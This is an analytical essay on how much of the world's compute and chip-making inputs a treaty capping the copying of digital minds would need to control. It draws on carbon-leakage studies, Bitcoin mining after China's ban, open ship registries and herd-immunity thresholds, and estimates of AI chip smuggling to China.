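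| Leakage rate | Origin of the rate | Haven's share of world compute after relocation | Doublings saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Median in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* | 1.6% | 0.7 |
| 14% | Average in the same paper | 3.8% | 2.0 |
| 27% | Average of the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed | 6.4% | 2.8 |
| 130% | Highest estimate in any of the models discussed here | 27% | 5.2 |

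#### Leakage above 100 per cent

The 130% leakage rate comes from *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage* (Babiker, 2005). At that rate, climate policy in the industrialised countries raises world emissions. The United Nations climate panel's fourth assessment (IPCC, 2007) gives Babiker's full range as 25% to 130% and attributes the high figures to three assumptions: production gets cheaper as it grows, a few large companies respond strategically to one another, and customers do not care where a product was made because all versions are identical.

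The IPCC considered such outcomes unlikely in practice. Transport costs, local market conditions, differences between products and incomplete information all favour local producers. Industries that can move abroad account for only 15–20% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions, and governments usually exempt or protect them. But these objections are much weaker for digital minds. Most mental work can move abroad, unlike power stations and housing. A copy in the haven does the same work as a copy at home, its output costs almost nothing to transport, and a developer who has trained one mind can run it a million times without training it again.

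Low observed leakage may also reflect weak regulation. Chen and colleagues point out that most of the European studies cover years when generous free permits protected vulnerable industries. China's pilot schemes charged an average of only $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide, yet researchers still found that companies moved investment and emissions away from them. In the example with u at 10%, owners could triple their income by moving, a far stronger incentive than most carbon prices have created.

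Two indirect forms of carbon leakage also have close equivalents under a cap on copying. When a carbon price reduces demand for fossil fuels, their world price falls and unregulated countries burn more. The cap would similarly reduce the earnings of ordinary machines in the covered area, by about a quarter in the same example, so the haven might buy chips more cheaply. The second form, the spread of technology, would help the cap. If the cap's members developed good mindless substitutes for minds, employers in the haven could use them too and would need fewer copies.

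### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin mining is a closer comparison, because miners, like digital minds, need only machines, electricity and a network connection. Miners run specialised computers that compete for newly issued coins. According to Fortune (2021), researchers at Cambridge put China's share of the global hashrate, the network's total computing power, at 75% in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021. The Chinese government began a crackdown in May 2021 and banned mining in June.

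Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives the most detailed account of what followed. It uses data from mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and can tell roughly where each one connects from. China's reported share of the world's hashrate fell to zero in July and August 2021. The American share rose from 11% in January 2021 to 35% in August and 38% the following January. Kazakhstan, a country of about 20 million people, had 18% by August.

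Total hashrate fell to a low of 57 exahashes (billion billion calculations) per second on 27 June. By 21 December it had reached 194, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248. So in about six months the industry replaced most of the capacity it had lost in China, previously its largest host country. The ban itself made this worthwhile, because Bitcoin issues coins at a nearly fixed rate and the remaining machines earned more when Chinese ones went offline.

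The ban caused only part of the shift. The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* reports that China's share had been declining for a year before the ban, as institutional investors in North America became more prominent.

Kazakhstan's experience is less encouraging for a haven. After its hashrate peaked in October, repeated power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to suspend work. The government raised taxes and began cracking down on unregistered miners, and by January the country's share had fallen to 13%. Departing miners could also choose among other countries, including the United States and Canada. If 99% of the world's compute were under a cap, owners could go only to the haven, and they would all need its limited electricity. If the haven's share of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 grew from 1% to 5%, its power needs would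 rise from about 0.2 gigawatts to 1.1.

#### The hidden return

In September 2021, China's reported share of bitcoin mining jumped from zero to 22%. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that miners could have built so much secret capacity in a month. It thinks many had never stopped, and had used foreign proxy servers to make their machines appear to be abroad. They hid their activity until they thought it was safe, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*. They also used electricity from outside the public grid and spread their machines over many small sites.

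Four years after the ban, Bitcoin News reported that China had 14% of world hashrate, the third-largest share, according to a map by the mining company Luxor. That was 145 exahashes per second, nearly five times the Cambridge figure for September 2021. Newer machines account for some of the increase, and the two sources may not be fully comparable. Still, a substantial part of the industry was operating in a country whose government had banned it outright and had exceptional powers of surveillance.

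A cap could also leak inside the area it covers. If secret operators used 1% of the machines there, they would run about as many copies as the original haven. If a single server can run thirty minds, they might not need large buildings. But hidden operators would find it harder than a haven would to raise money, buy hardware or sell their work, so they would probably grow more slowly.

The Cambridge researchers also cite work suggesting that the ban worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint. Similarly, if a treaty capped copying partly to prevent copies from having poor lives, the copies that moved to the haven might live under worse rules than the ones the treaty replaced.

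### Ships that changed their flags

In shipping, a small leak became a majority. Every merchant ship is subject to the law of the country where its owner registers it. Some countries run open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships and often impose lighter rules. Liberia set one up in 1948, and by 1967, according to *Open Registers* (2010), it had overtaken the United Kingdom's as the largest in the world.

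The Geography of Transport Systems' *Largest Countries of Ship Registry, 2020* estimates that open registries had 5% of world tonnage in 1950, 25% in 1980, 55% in 1995 and 72% in 2021. Between 1950 and 1995, the ratio of open-registry tonnage to all other tonnage rose about 23-fold, doubling every ten years. Open-registry tonnage therefore grew 7% a year faster than the rest.

The newest figures are in *Maritime and other transport* (2026) from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade agency. At the start of 2026, Liberia's register had 447 million deadweight tons of carrying capacity, Panama's had 350 million and the Marshall Islands' had 318 million. Schuler (2026), in *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption*, gives the world total as 2.53 billion, so these three small countries have 44% of it. With Singapore and Hong Kong, the top five registries have 58%. ISL's *Over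 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* puts the share of the ten largest open registries at 55%.

The savings that drove this shift were fairly modest. The Geography of Transport Systems reports that operating costs are 12% to 27% lower under an open registry than for traditional fleets, mostly because crews cost less. The owners usually stayed at home. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) shows that Greeks owned the most shipping capacity at the start of 2025 and registered 88% of it abroad. Similarly, a company could keep its offices and shareholders in the covered area and run its copies through a subsidiary in the haven.

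A country that controls a market can limit this kind of leakage. Indonesian shipowners register only 12% of their capacity abroad, probably because Indonesian law reserves domestic shipping for vessels under the national flag. Treaty members could similarly reserve some work for minds with permits, if they could tell which minds had done it. Ships must also meet international standards whatever their flag, and the choice of registry matters less as these standards have become stricter.

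A shipowner can register a ship in Liberia with paperwork and a fee, and the ship need never go there, but a haven has to house and power every machine. Like Liberia with its ships, the haven may earn much less than its number of machines would suggest. If foreign owners take most of the profits out of the country, its government and residents will have less to invest in expansion, though the owners may buy more machines for the haven themselves.

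### Relocated machines that multiply

Digital minds that move to a haven can design and finance their successors and, with robots, build them. A factory that moves abroad to avoid a carbon price cannot do this, and neither can a ship or a Bitcoin-mining computer, though their owners may use the profits to build more.

In the worked example, owners moved four units of compute to the haven. At one doubling a year, those four units become 32 after three years, more than the 20 units' worth of minds that the cap originally removed from the covered area. Leakage measured in the first year would have been only 20%. With yearly doubling, keeping one machine out of the haven at the start reduces the haven's later size as much as keeping out eight machines three years later.

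## How much coverage a cap needs

Keeping machines out of the haven in its early years delays the crossover, but the cap lasts only if the haven's population stops gaining on the covered population. Owning 99% of the world's compute gives the treaty's members little protection if the haven can build its own. If the covered population is frozen and the haven's would otherwise double every year, members could stop the haven from gaining by controlling about 78% of the supplies it uses to build compute.

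Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much coverage a cap on copying would need. The formulas and worked figures below are original unless a source is named. The figures use the same wear-out rate as the earlier examples, d = 0.2 a year, so a machine lasts five years on average.

### What the members might control

Coverage is the share of a resource that the cap's enforcers control. A treaty can have very different coverage of existing compute, new chips and the inputs a haven needs to expand. If the treaty's members own 99% of the world's machines but buy all their chips from a factory in the haven, they cover 99% of existing compute and none of the new chips. If they own only half of the machines, but one member is the only country that makes a tool every chip factory needs, they cover all of the haven's supply of that tool.

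A machine's location determines whether it counts as covered compute. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft AI treaty, notes that countries outside the treaty could still rent chips inside it over the network. Inspectors would monitor those chips like any others, and members could ban such rentals if they had to. Under a cap on copying, a rented machine in the covered area needs permits for the minds it runs, even if all its users live in the haven.

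The difference between existing and new chips also matters for AI treaties. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt led by the United States and China. Their draft calls for finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones. They argue that the search is worth the trouble because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not just their proportion, in reply to critics who object that new chips will soon outnumber the old ones.

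That is a good answer for a ban on training, since a fixed amount of compute may be enough to train one dangerous system. The majority test for a cap compares two populations, so any stock of uncovered machines that can grow matters, however small it is. A fixed stock would matter less and less if the permitted population kept rising.

### Existing compute

The crossover formula gives a finite time for a haven of any size if the haven's growth rate g is greater than the rate r that the cap allows. If the capped population is frozen and the haven doubles every year, raising coverage from 99% to 99.9% delays the crossover by only 3.3 years.

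The world's stock of compute is equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, so a haven that began with a single eight-chip server would need about 21 doublings to match the rest. For the cap to last thirty years, the members would have to leave less than a billionth of the world's compute uncovered, or about a fiftieth of one chip. The cap would therefore have to cover all existing compute, unless something else slowed the haven down.

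Several writers on AI reach a similar conclusion without a formula. Bostrom and Shulman say society must be able to govern what happens on "any hardware" that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers. Scher and colleagues say a halt must extend to all countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the two countries made a deal without global enforcement, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are also delays, although here the outsiders catch up through research, without needing to multiply their machines.

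The nearest published coverage figure is also about AI development. The blog post *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the US and China to regulate AI jointly. The group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. If one government hid the other 1.5% and used them to train a military AI, the group calculates that it would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Additional Research for Plan A* says that the group's members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the group remains substantially uncertain about them. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the same plan, estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare.

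Both percentages are estimates of how much compute governments could find, not how much a treaty needs to cover. The decade also depends on the number of hidden chips staying small. If minds on the hidden 1.5% could double their hardware every year, they would match a population held constant on the other 98.5% in about six years.

### A haven that cannot replace its own machines

Suppose now that the haven builds too little to make up for wear. Let H be its compute and m the compute that arrives from outside each year, whether smugglers bring it or foreign owners move it there. The haven's compute then changes each year by

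(a − d)H + m

where a is the build rate. If the replacement ratio R, which is a divided by d, is below 1, each machine pays for less than one successor. The haven then grows or shrinks until the inflow just makes up for the net loss, which happens when H equals

m / (d − a)

The table shows the haven's final size if m is 0.1% of covered compute a year. The last column gives the time the haven takes to get halfway from its starting size to its final size.

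| Build rate (a) | Replacement ratio (R) | Haven's final size, as a share of covered compute | Years to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5% | 3.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 1% | 7 |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 2% | 14 |
| 0.19 | 0.95 | 10% | 69 |
| 0.20 | 1 | no limit | – |

A haven that builds nothing shrinks from 1% to about 0.5%. With the same inflow, a haven that replaces three quarters of its losses ends up four times as large as one that builds nothing, because each smuggled machine leads to an average of 0.75 more, each of those leads to another 0.75, and so on. If a haven replaces a fraction R of its losses, each smuggled machine results in a total of 1/(1 − R) machines, including itself.

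The change at R = 1 is more gradual than it looks in the table. At a build rate of exactly 0.2, the haven gains only the inflow, a tenth of a percentage point a year, and would need almost a thousand years to match the covered area's compute. At 0.25, it would need about 70 years. If R rises slightly above 1, the treaty has failed in principle, but its members would have decades to notice and respond.

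The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, relies on this kind of decline in its answer to people who think a halt is pointless unless every country joins. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so the stock should shrink in countries that can neither make nor import them. With d at 0.2 and no inflow, the haven would lose half its compute every three and a half years.

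#### How many of the new chips

If the haven can't build chips and a fixed share of the world's new chips leaks to it each year, it eventually holds that same share of all compute, because machines wear out equally fast on both sides. This is true even if world chip production is growing. The cap then passes the majority test if the members control more than 1/(1 + u) of new chips.

| Covered compute open to minds (u) | Share of new chips the members must control |
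|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% |

A strict cap needs much better control of chips than a loose one, because the haven needs fewer machines to outnumber the permitted minds.

These percentages apply to a treaty that reserves a share of compute for minds. If a treaty instead freezes the number of minds while chip production keeps growing, a constant percentage leak becomes a growing number of chips. Suppose 0.5% of new chips leak to a haven that makes none of its own, and world production grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly the recent rate for AI chips. The haven's population could match the frozen one in under six years, even if the frozen population filled all the covered compute at the start. To protect a fixed number of minds, the members would have to keep the leak from growing in absolute terms.

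### How much of the haven's supply to deny

A haven with an R above 1 needs no inflow to keep growing, so the members have to bring its build rate down. Expansion inputs are whatever the haven uses to make or buy new compute, such as chips, chipmaking tools and generators. If enforcers deny it a fraction q of them, and building falls in proportion, its growth rate becomes a(1 − q) − d. The haven stops gaining on the covered population when

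a(1 − q) − d ≤ r

which means that q must be at least 1 − (d + r)/a. Against a frozen population, where r is zero, this simplifies to

q ≥ 1 − 1/R

Any q above that level makes the haven shrink. The table gives the threshold for havens of different speeds. The last column is for a cap that lets the covered population grow at r = 0.2, or about 22% a year.

| Haven's doubling time without controls | Replacement ratio (R) | Inputs to deny, frozen population | Inputs to deny, r = 0.2 |
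|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.2 | 19% | none |
| 3 years | 2.2 | 54% | 7% |
| 1 year | 4.5 | 78% | 55% |
| 6 months | 7.9 | 87% | 75% |
| 1 month | 43 | 98% | 95% |

The haven's starting size does not appear in the formula, so the required percentage of denial is the same for a haven with 10% of the world's compute as for one with a millionth of it. The larger haven will presumably find it easier to make things at home, though.

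Letting the covered population grow helps a great deal if copying in the haven is slow, but hardly at all if it is fast. The drawback is that at r = 0.2 the permitted population grows more than sevenfold in ten years.

Denying a haven some of its inputs is much more useful than partial coverage of existing compute. If a haven would otherwise double yearly, denying it half its inputs delays the crossover from 6.6 years to nearly 19, and denying it 70%, still short of the threshold, delays it to about 68. Each additional percentage point denied delays the crossover by more than the last.

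Capped minds may start in the minority even when coverage meets the threshold. With u at 0.1%, a haven with 1% of the compute outnumbers the capped minds ten to one at the start. Under complete denial, the haven's hardware would shrink each year by a fifth of its current size, and capped minds would become the majority after about 12 years. With 90% denial and a haven that would otherwise double every year, this would take 21 years.

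The coverage a cap needs also depends on how quickly machines wear out. If machines lasted ten years on average instead of five, the members would have to deny 87% of inputs, up from 78%, to stop the growth of a haven that would otherwise double yearly. If machines never wore out, the haven would still grow slowly even with 99% of its inputs denied.

q is the fraction denied of all the inputs the haven would have used, including those it makes itself. If the haven imports 80% of its inputs and the members block 90% of those imports, they deny it only 72% of its inputs, which is not quite enough to stop yearly doubling.

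### The vaccination threshold

Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out how many people to vaccinate. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. According to *Can the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Variant Confer Natural Immunity against COVID-19?*, an infection in a simple model can no longer sustain itself once a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune. For measles this fraction is about 95%, which corresponds to an R₀ of 20. A haven that doubles monthly has an R of 43, about twice that of measles, and one that doubles yearly has a much lower R than measles.

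The two formulas match because both ratios are a rate multiplied by a lifetime. *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold* gives R₀ as the infection rate times the average time a person stays infectious. A machine in the haven builds or pays for *a* new units per year and lasts 1/*d* years on average, so its R is *a*/*d*. The condition is also the same. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* describes the aim of all vaccination programmes as getting the current reproduction number below 1 without having to change how people mix.

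If a vaccine works in only 90% of people, a programme must reach more of them, and the required coverage is (1 − 1/R₀) divided by 0.9. The same calculation applies if a haven can replace a tenth of whatever enforcers deny it. To stop yearly doubling, enforcers would have to apply their controls to 86% of inputs instead of 78%. Stopping monthly doubling would require 108%, which is impossible, so slightly leaky controls can contain a slow haven but not a fast one.

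But unlike copying, an epidemic leaves fewer people to infect as it spreads, because those who recover are usually immune for a while. When a machine in the haven wears out, the next one is no harder to build. Vaccination may also protect a person for years without further effort, whereas the members would have to keep denying inputs for as long as they wanted the cap to last.

Vaccination also covers the people through whom a disease would spread. A treaty that signs up 78% of the world's countries, or 78% of its compute, does not necessarily deny the haven 78% of its inputs, since the remaining countries may be able to supply everything it needs. Unlike a virus that runs short of hosts, a haven that runs short of inputs can offer a higher price for whatever still gets through, and it can pay more as it grows richer.

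Bringing a haven below the threshold may also bring less relief than people expect. *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies* warns that reaching herd immunity does not mean an epidemic is over, and a haven just below the threshold declines even more slowly than most epidemics. At 80% denial, a haven that would otherwise double yearly shrinks by about 2% a year and takes more than thirty years to halve. If enforcement lapsed at any point, the haven would go back to doubling yearly.

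The simple formula also assumes that it doesn't matter who gets vaccinated. *Comparing the impact of vaccination strategies on the spread of COVID-19* tested that assumption in simulations with an R₀ of 2 and a vaccine that was 90% effective. Targeting households achieved herd immunity with 48% of the population vaccinated, while vaccinating people at random required 61% and starting with the oldest required 89%. Members of a treaty on copying would similarly have to choose which of the haven's inputs to control, and a good choice could reduce the coverage they need by even more.

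### One input that nothing can replace

Suppose every unit of compute needs a fixed amount of each of several inputs, and none can replace another. The haven can then build only as many units as its scarcest input allows. If enforcers deny it 78% of one input, building falls by 78%, even if it has unlimited supplies of the others. The members could achieve this without restricting the haven's trade in steel, concrete and generators.

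A treaty with limited membership could work as well as one that covered nearly the whole world if its members included everyone who makes an essential input. Coverage of that input would then be complete, whoever owned the rest of the world's machines. MIRI argues on these grounds that partial adoption need not ruin a halt to superintelligence, provided that the coalition controls the equipment for making advanced chips. This can be reconciled with Scher and colleagues' insistence on covering all countries, because a coalition that controls such an input can restrain countries that never signed the treaty. Chips are the obvious candidate, since a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

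Controlling several inputs slows the haven little more than controlling one of them equally tightly. Suppose enforcers deny the haven 70% of its chips and 70% of its generators. The haven still has 30% of each, enough to build at 30% of its former rate, so the second control adds nothing to the first. The second control is useful mainly as insurance in case the first fails. Members with a limited budget would do better to raise their control of one essential input to 78% or more.

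The effect may also take time, because if the input is a durable tool, the haven can keep using the ones it already owns. But a fixed set of tools makes a fixed number of chips each year, so the haven's production acts like the constant inflow m and does not compound. A factory with an annual output equal to 1% of covered compute, maintained but never expanded, would support a haven with compute equal to 5% of covered compute. The haven would run a majority of copies only if u were below 5%.

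#### What substitutes do to the threshold

All of this depends on the input having no substitute. Suppose that, for the same effort, the best substitute lets the haven build a fraction k of the compute it could have built with the original. If enforcers deny it the original completely, its growth rate becomes ka − d, and it keeps growing whenever k is greater than 1/R. A substitute 22% as good is enough to sustain growth in a haven that would double yearly with the original, and 2.3% is enough in one that would double monthly. So chips that nobody in the covered area would buy could still defeat the controls.

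Consumer electronics are one possible substitute. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of Plan A, considers whether someone could train a frontier AI model on ordinary phones and computers. By the plan's estimate, this would require linking 5–10% of all those in the world, which nobody could do secretly. Small chips are much less effective when linked, because of communication delays and limited memory. If consumer hardware production looked likely to roughly double, the plan suggests limiting it with tradable permits or redesigning the chips so that they can't train AI.

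A haven might get more out of such hardware than a training project would. Training one large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas copies of a mind can run on separate machines, as long as each has enough memory for one copy. Nobody knows how much memory a digital mind would need, so whether consumer chips would reach the 22% mark is uncertain.

Research in the haven could also produce new substitutes. MIRI concedes that countries outside its proposed agreement might keep improving chips and algorithms. In the extreme case, this could cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, though MIRI thinks that would take a rogue state with little compute many years. A control that works when the treaty begins may therefore stop working later, so members would have to keep checking k as well as q.

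#### Better software as a substitute for hardware

The haven can also run more minds on the machines it already has. If the number of minds per unit of compute rises at a rate e, the haven's population grows at a(1 − q) − d + e. If the number of permitted minds is frozen, even complete denial (q = 1) fails when e is greater than d. At d = 0.2, this happens when the number of minds per unit of compute rises by more than about 22% a year.

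Software for today's AI systems has been improving faster than that. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. They want to restrict research as well as chips, because inspectors would otherwise have to watch for smaller clusters every year. Epoch AI's figures show a yearly gain of nearly 1.8-fold for running AI agents, which is closer to running minds than training is. That gain puts e at 0.57. At that rate, a haven with 1% of the world's compute and no new chips would match a frozen population in about 12 years, by which time more than nine tenths of its machines would have worn out.

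This would require software to become nearly 1,200 times as efficient, and a faithful emulation of a human brain may not allow a gain anywhere near that large. If the treaty limits minds' share of compute instead of their number, e no longer affects the comparison, provided that both sides can use the better software.

### Hidden copying inside the covered area

The same reasoning applies to people who secretly run unpermitted minds within the covered area. Inspectors can search there, which they can't do in the haven. Let δ be the rate at which they find and close hidden sites, so that an average site lasts 1/δ years before they reach it. If n is the amount of compute that newly goes into hiding each year, total hidden compute changes each year by

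(a − d − δ)X + n

where X is the hidden compute at the time. Inspection works like extra wear. It shortens the life of each machine and lowers the replacement ratio from a/d to a/(d + δ). Hidden compute stays limited only if δ is greater than a − d, which is the growth rate g of a site that nobody has found. Inspectors must therefore find sites, on average, in less than 1/g years. For sites that double yearly, that is about 17 months. For sites that double monthly, it is 44 days.

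If inspectors take an average of 12 months to find a hidden site, and sites double in size every year, a site is on average about three times its original size when they find it. About one site in 800 grows a hundredfold before they find it. If inspectors take an average of 24 months, about one in 28 does, and those few sites hold so much of the compute that total hidden compute doubles every 3.6 years, even though inspectors eventually find every site.

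The number of sites can also grow even when the average time to find them is below the limit. Suppose inspectors take an average of 12 months to find nine tenths of sites, but 36 months to find the rest, which are harder to detect. The average across all sites is 14.4 months, below the limit of 17. But the harder sites double about every two years while the others decline, so the harder ones eventually dominate, as in the demographers' theorem. Inspectors therefore need to meet the time limit for each type of site separately.

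#### Detection that improves with size

Large sites are easier to find than small ones, partly because they use more power. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives the example that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, which is visible to an electricity company, while 1,000 draw about one megawatt, similar to many hospitals and supermarkets. A site that escapes notice while small is therefore more likely to attract attention as it grows, which limits how large it can get.

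Suppose the yearly detection rate is proportional to a site's size and equals 1 for a site with 1,000 chips, so that inspectors would need a year on average to find it if it stayed that size. These numbers are invented for the example. A site that starts very small then has a chance of about

e^(−x/(1000g))

of reaching x chips before inspectors find it. If it doubles yearly, the typical limit is about 700 chips, and fewer than one site in a thousand reaches 5,000. If it doubles monthly, the limit is about 8,300 chips, and more than half of all sites reach 5,000. Twelve times the growth rate gives sites twelve times as large, but there is still a limit, whereas with a constant detection rate a lucky site could grow indefinitely.

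Scher and colleagues' plan for registering existing chips follows a similar pattern. Authorities would register all clusters larger than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest, down to 16 chips, within two years. This timetable is for a future treaty, and nobody has tried it. If inspectors could find new hidden sites equally quickly, a site with 100 chips that doubled monthly could grow about tenfold in the 100 days they need to find it. Once it reached 1,000 chips, they would need only ten more days, during which it could grow by about a quarter. The 100-day limit is too slow by the 44-day standard, but the 10-day limit for larger sites would stop the growth.

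A limit on the size of each site does not limit the number of sites. If hidden operators can pay for new sites with earnings from old ones, total hidden compute may keep growing even though every site stays small. The time limit then also applies to small sites, which are the hardest to find.

Controlling new chips makes the inspectors' task much easier, because hidden sites need inputs too. If enforcers deny hidden operators a fraction q of the inputs they need, inspectors have 1/(a(1 − q) − d) years on average to find a site. Denying half of the inputs extends this limit from 17 months to about four years for sites that would otherwise double yearly, and from 44 days to 90 for sites that would otherwise double monthly. At 90% denial, inspectors would have about 18 months to find sites that would otherwise double monthly, and sites that would otherwise double yearly would shrink even without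 inspections.

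## Whether control of chips could supply that coverage

The countries that make advanced chips could probably deny a small haven well over 78% of its inputs, the share it would have to lose to stop yearly doubling. All of them, including China, would have to take part, and their controls would have to leak less than current US restrictions on selling AI chips to China. Those restrictions are the closest existing test of the policy, although they aim to slow a large rival rather than contain a small state.

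### Where the compute is

Most AI compute is in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share at 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

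A treaty between the United States and China alone would therefore cover about 82% of this compute. If a single haven held the other 18% and its population of digital minds doubled every year, it would match the two countries' frozen population in a little over two years.

Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Inspectors could reach most of the world's AI machines through these five companies, but they would have to check what each machine was running, because owners rent out so much of their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) were sold from 2022 to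 2025, and that about 9 million of them are commercially available to rent.

The country figures come from customs records, which are informative because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then export them. But customs officers can miss chips that arrive inside other goods. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that about 10% of the world's chips of all kinds enter the United States inside phones, computers and appliances.

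Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns AI chips by starting from the revenue that chip designers report and dividing the chips among buyers, using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. This method leaves out smuggling and doesn't show where the chips are. It also counts chips weeks or months before anyone switches them on.

Figures for China are the least certain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which counted supercomputers instead of chips, attributed 15% of total performance to China and 75% to the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers have verified.

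### How an AI chip is made

New chips are easier to control than existing ones because nearly all of them depend on the same few companies. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips that provide the large majority of AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*. Design, the first stage of production, is probably the weakest place for a control, because a design is a file that can be copied, and a haven full of capable minds could create its own.

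A factory then prints the design onto silicon with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Factories can make fairly dense chips on older machines by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower and more expensive.

The chip supply chain is narrowest at fabrication. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that almost all AI computing power comes from a single foundry in Taiwan, TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs.

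The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, a stack of memory chips that sits beside it. *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, an unsigned online chart whose figures are best treated as approximate, gives the Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung about 60% and 22% of this market. Packaging, which is done mostly in Taiwan, joins the memory to the processor through thousands of tiny connections. Other companies then assemble the packages into servers. The chart estimates that going from raw silicon to a working cluster takes four to six months, so a cut in production would begin to affect a haven within about half a year.

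No small group of companies controls electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that this much hardware needs over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses. A haven with 1% of the world's AI chips would need about 0.2 gigawatts, which could come from gas, solar power or a small nuclear reactor. Power may limit how fast a haven grows, but the treaty's members would find it hard to withhold.

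If Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands all joined and strictly enforced the treaty, the members could in principle deny a haven nearly all of the best chips, which is more than the 98% needed against monthly doubling. Without Taiwan, the members would control almost no new chips.

### What has leaked to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers nevertheless brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

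Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first starts with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted from legitimate channels or missing. Epoch AI adjusts this number down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected cases. It assumes that between 10% and 80% of diverted compute is discovered, with a central value of 25% that draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gives an estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

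The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each probably sells. It follows a method from CNAS (2025), an American think tank, which found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Sellers' descriptions implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. Using its own version of the method, Epoch AI estimates that about 700,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled by the end of 2025. This is fairly close to the first estimate, but the two are not fully independent because they both include some of the same chips and news stories.

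| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | to the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI | 2025 only | 480,000 | 189,000–1.3 million |

Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of the documented compute. In one, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. They allege that $510 million of servers went to China in April and May 2025. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026)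 describes a congressional inquiry into whether officials mishandled the investigation. Courts have not ruled on most of the allegations, although a smaller case over 1,776 H100s ended in a plea deal.

Trade statistics also suggest large leaks. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The more recent *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At the ratio of chips to power in OpenAI's data centres, that would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

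Nanos and his colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspect shipments in public trade data for 2026 alone. Part of their evidence is weak, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it sends them, so the two countries' figures would differ anyway. The prices are harder to explain without smuggling, because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines.

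#### The haven that this leak would sustain

Suppose a haven received as many smuggled chips each year as China did in 2025. The inflow m would be 480,000 H100-equivalents a year, or 2.4% of the 20 million in the world at the end of 2025. If the haven made no chips itself and a fifth of its machines wore out each year, its stock would level off at 480,000 / 0.2, or 2.4 million H100-equivalents. The table treats all 20 million as covered compute and holds that total constant. Only the smuggling figures come from Epoch AI.

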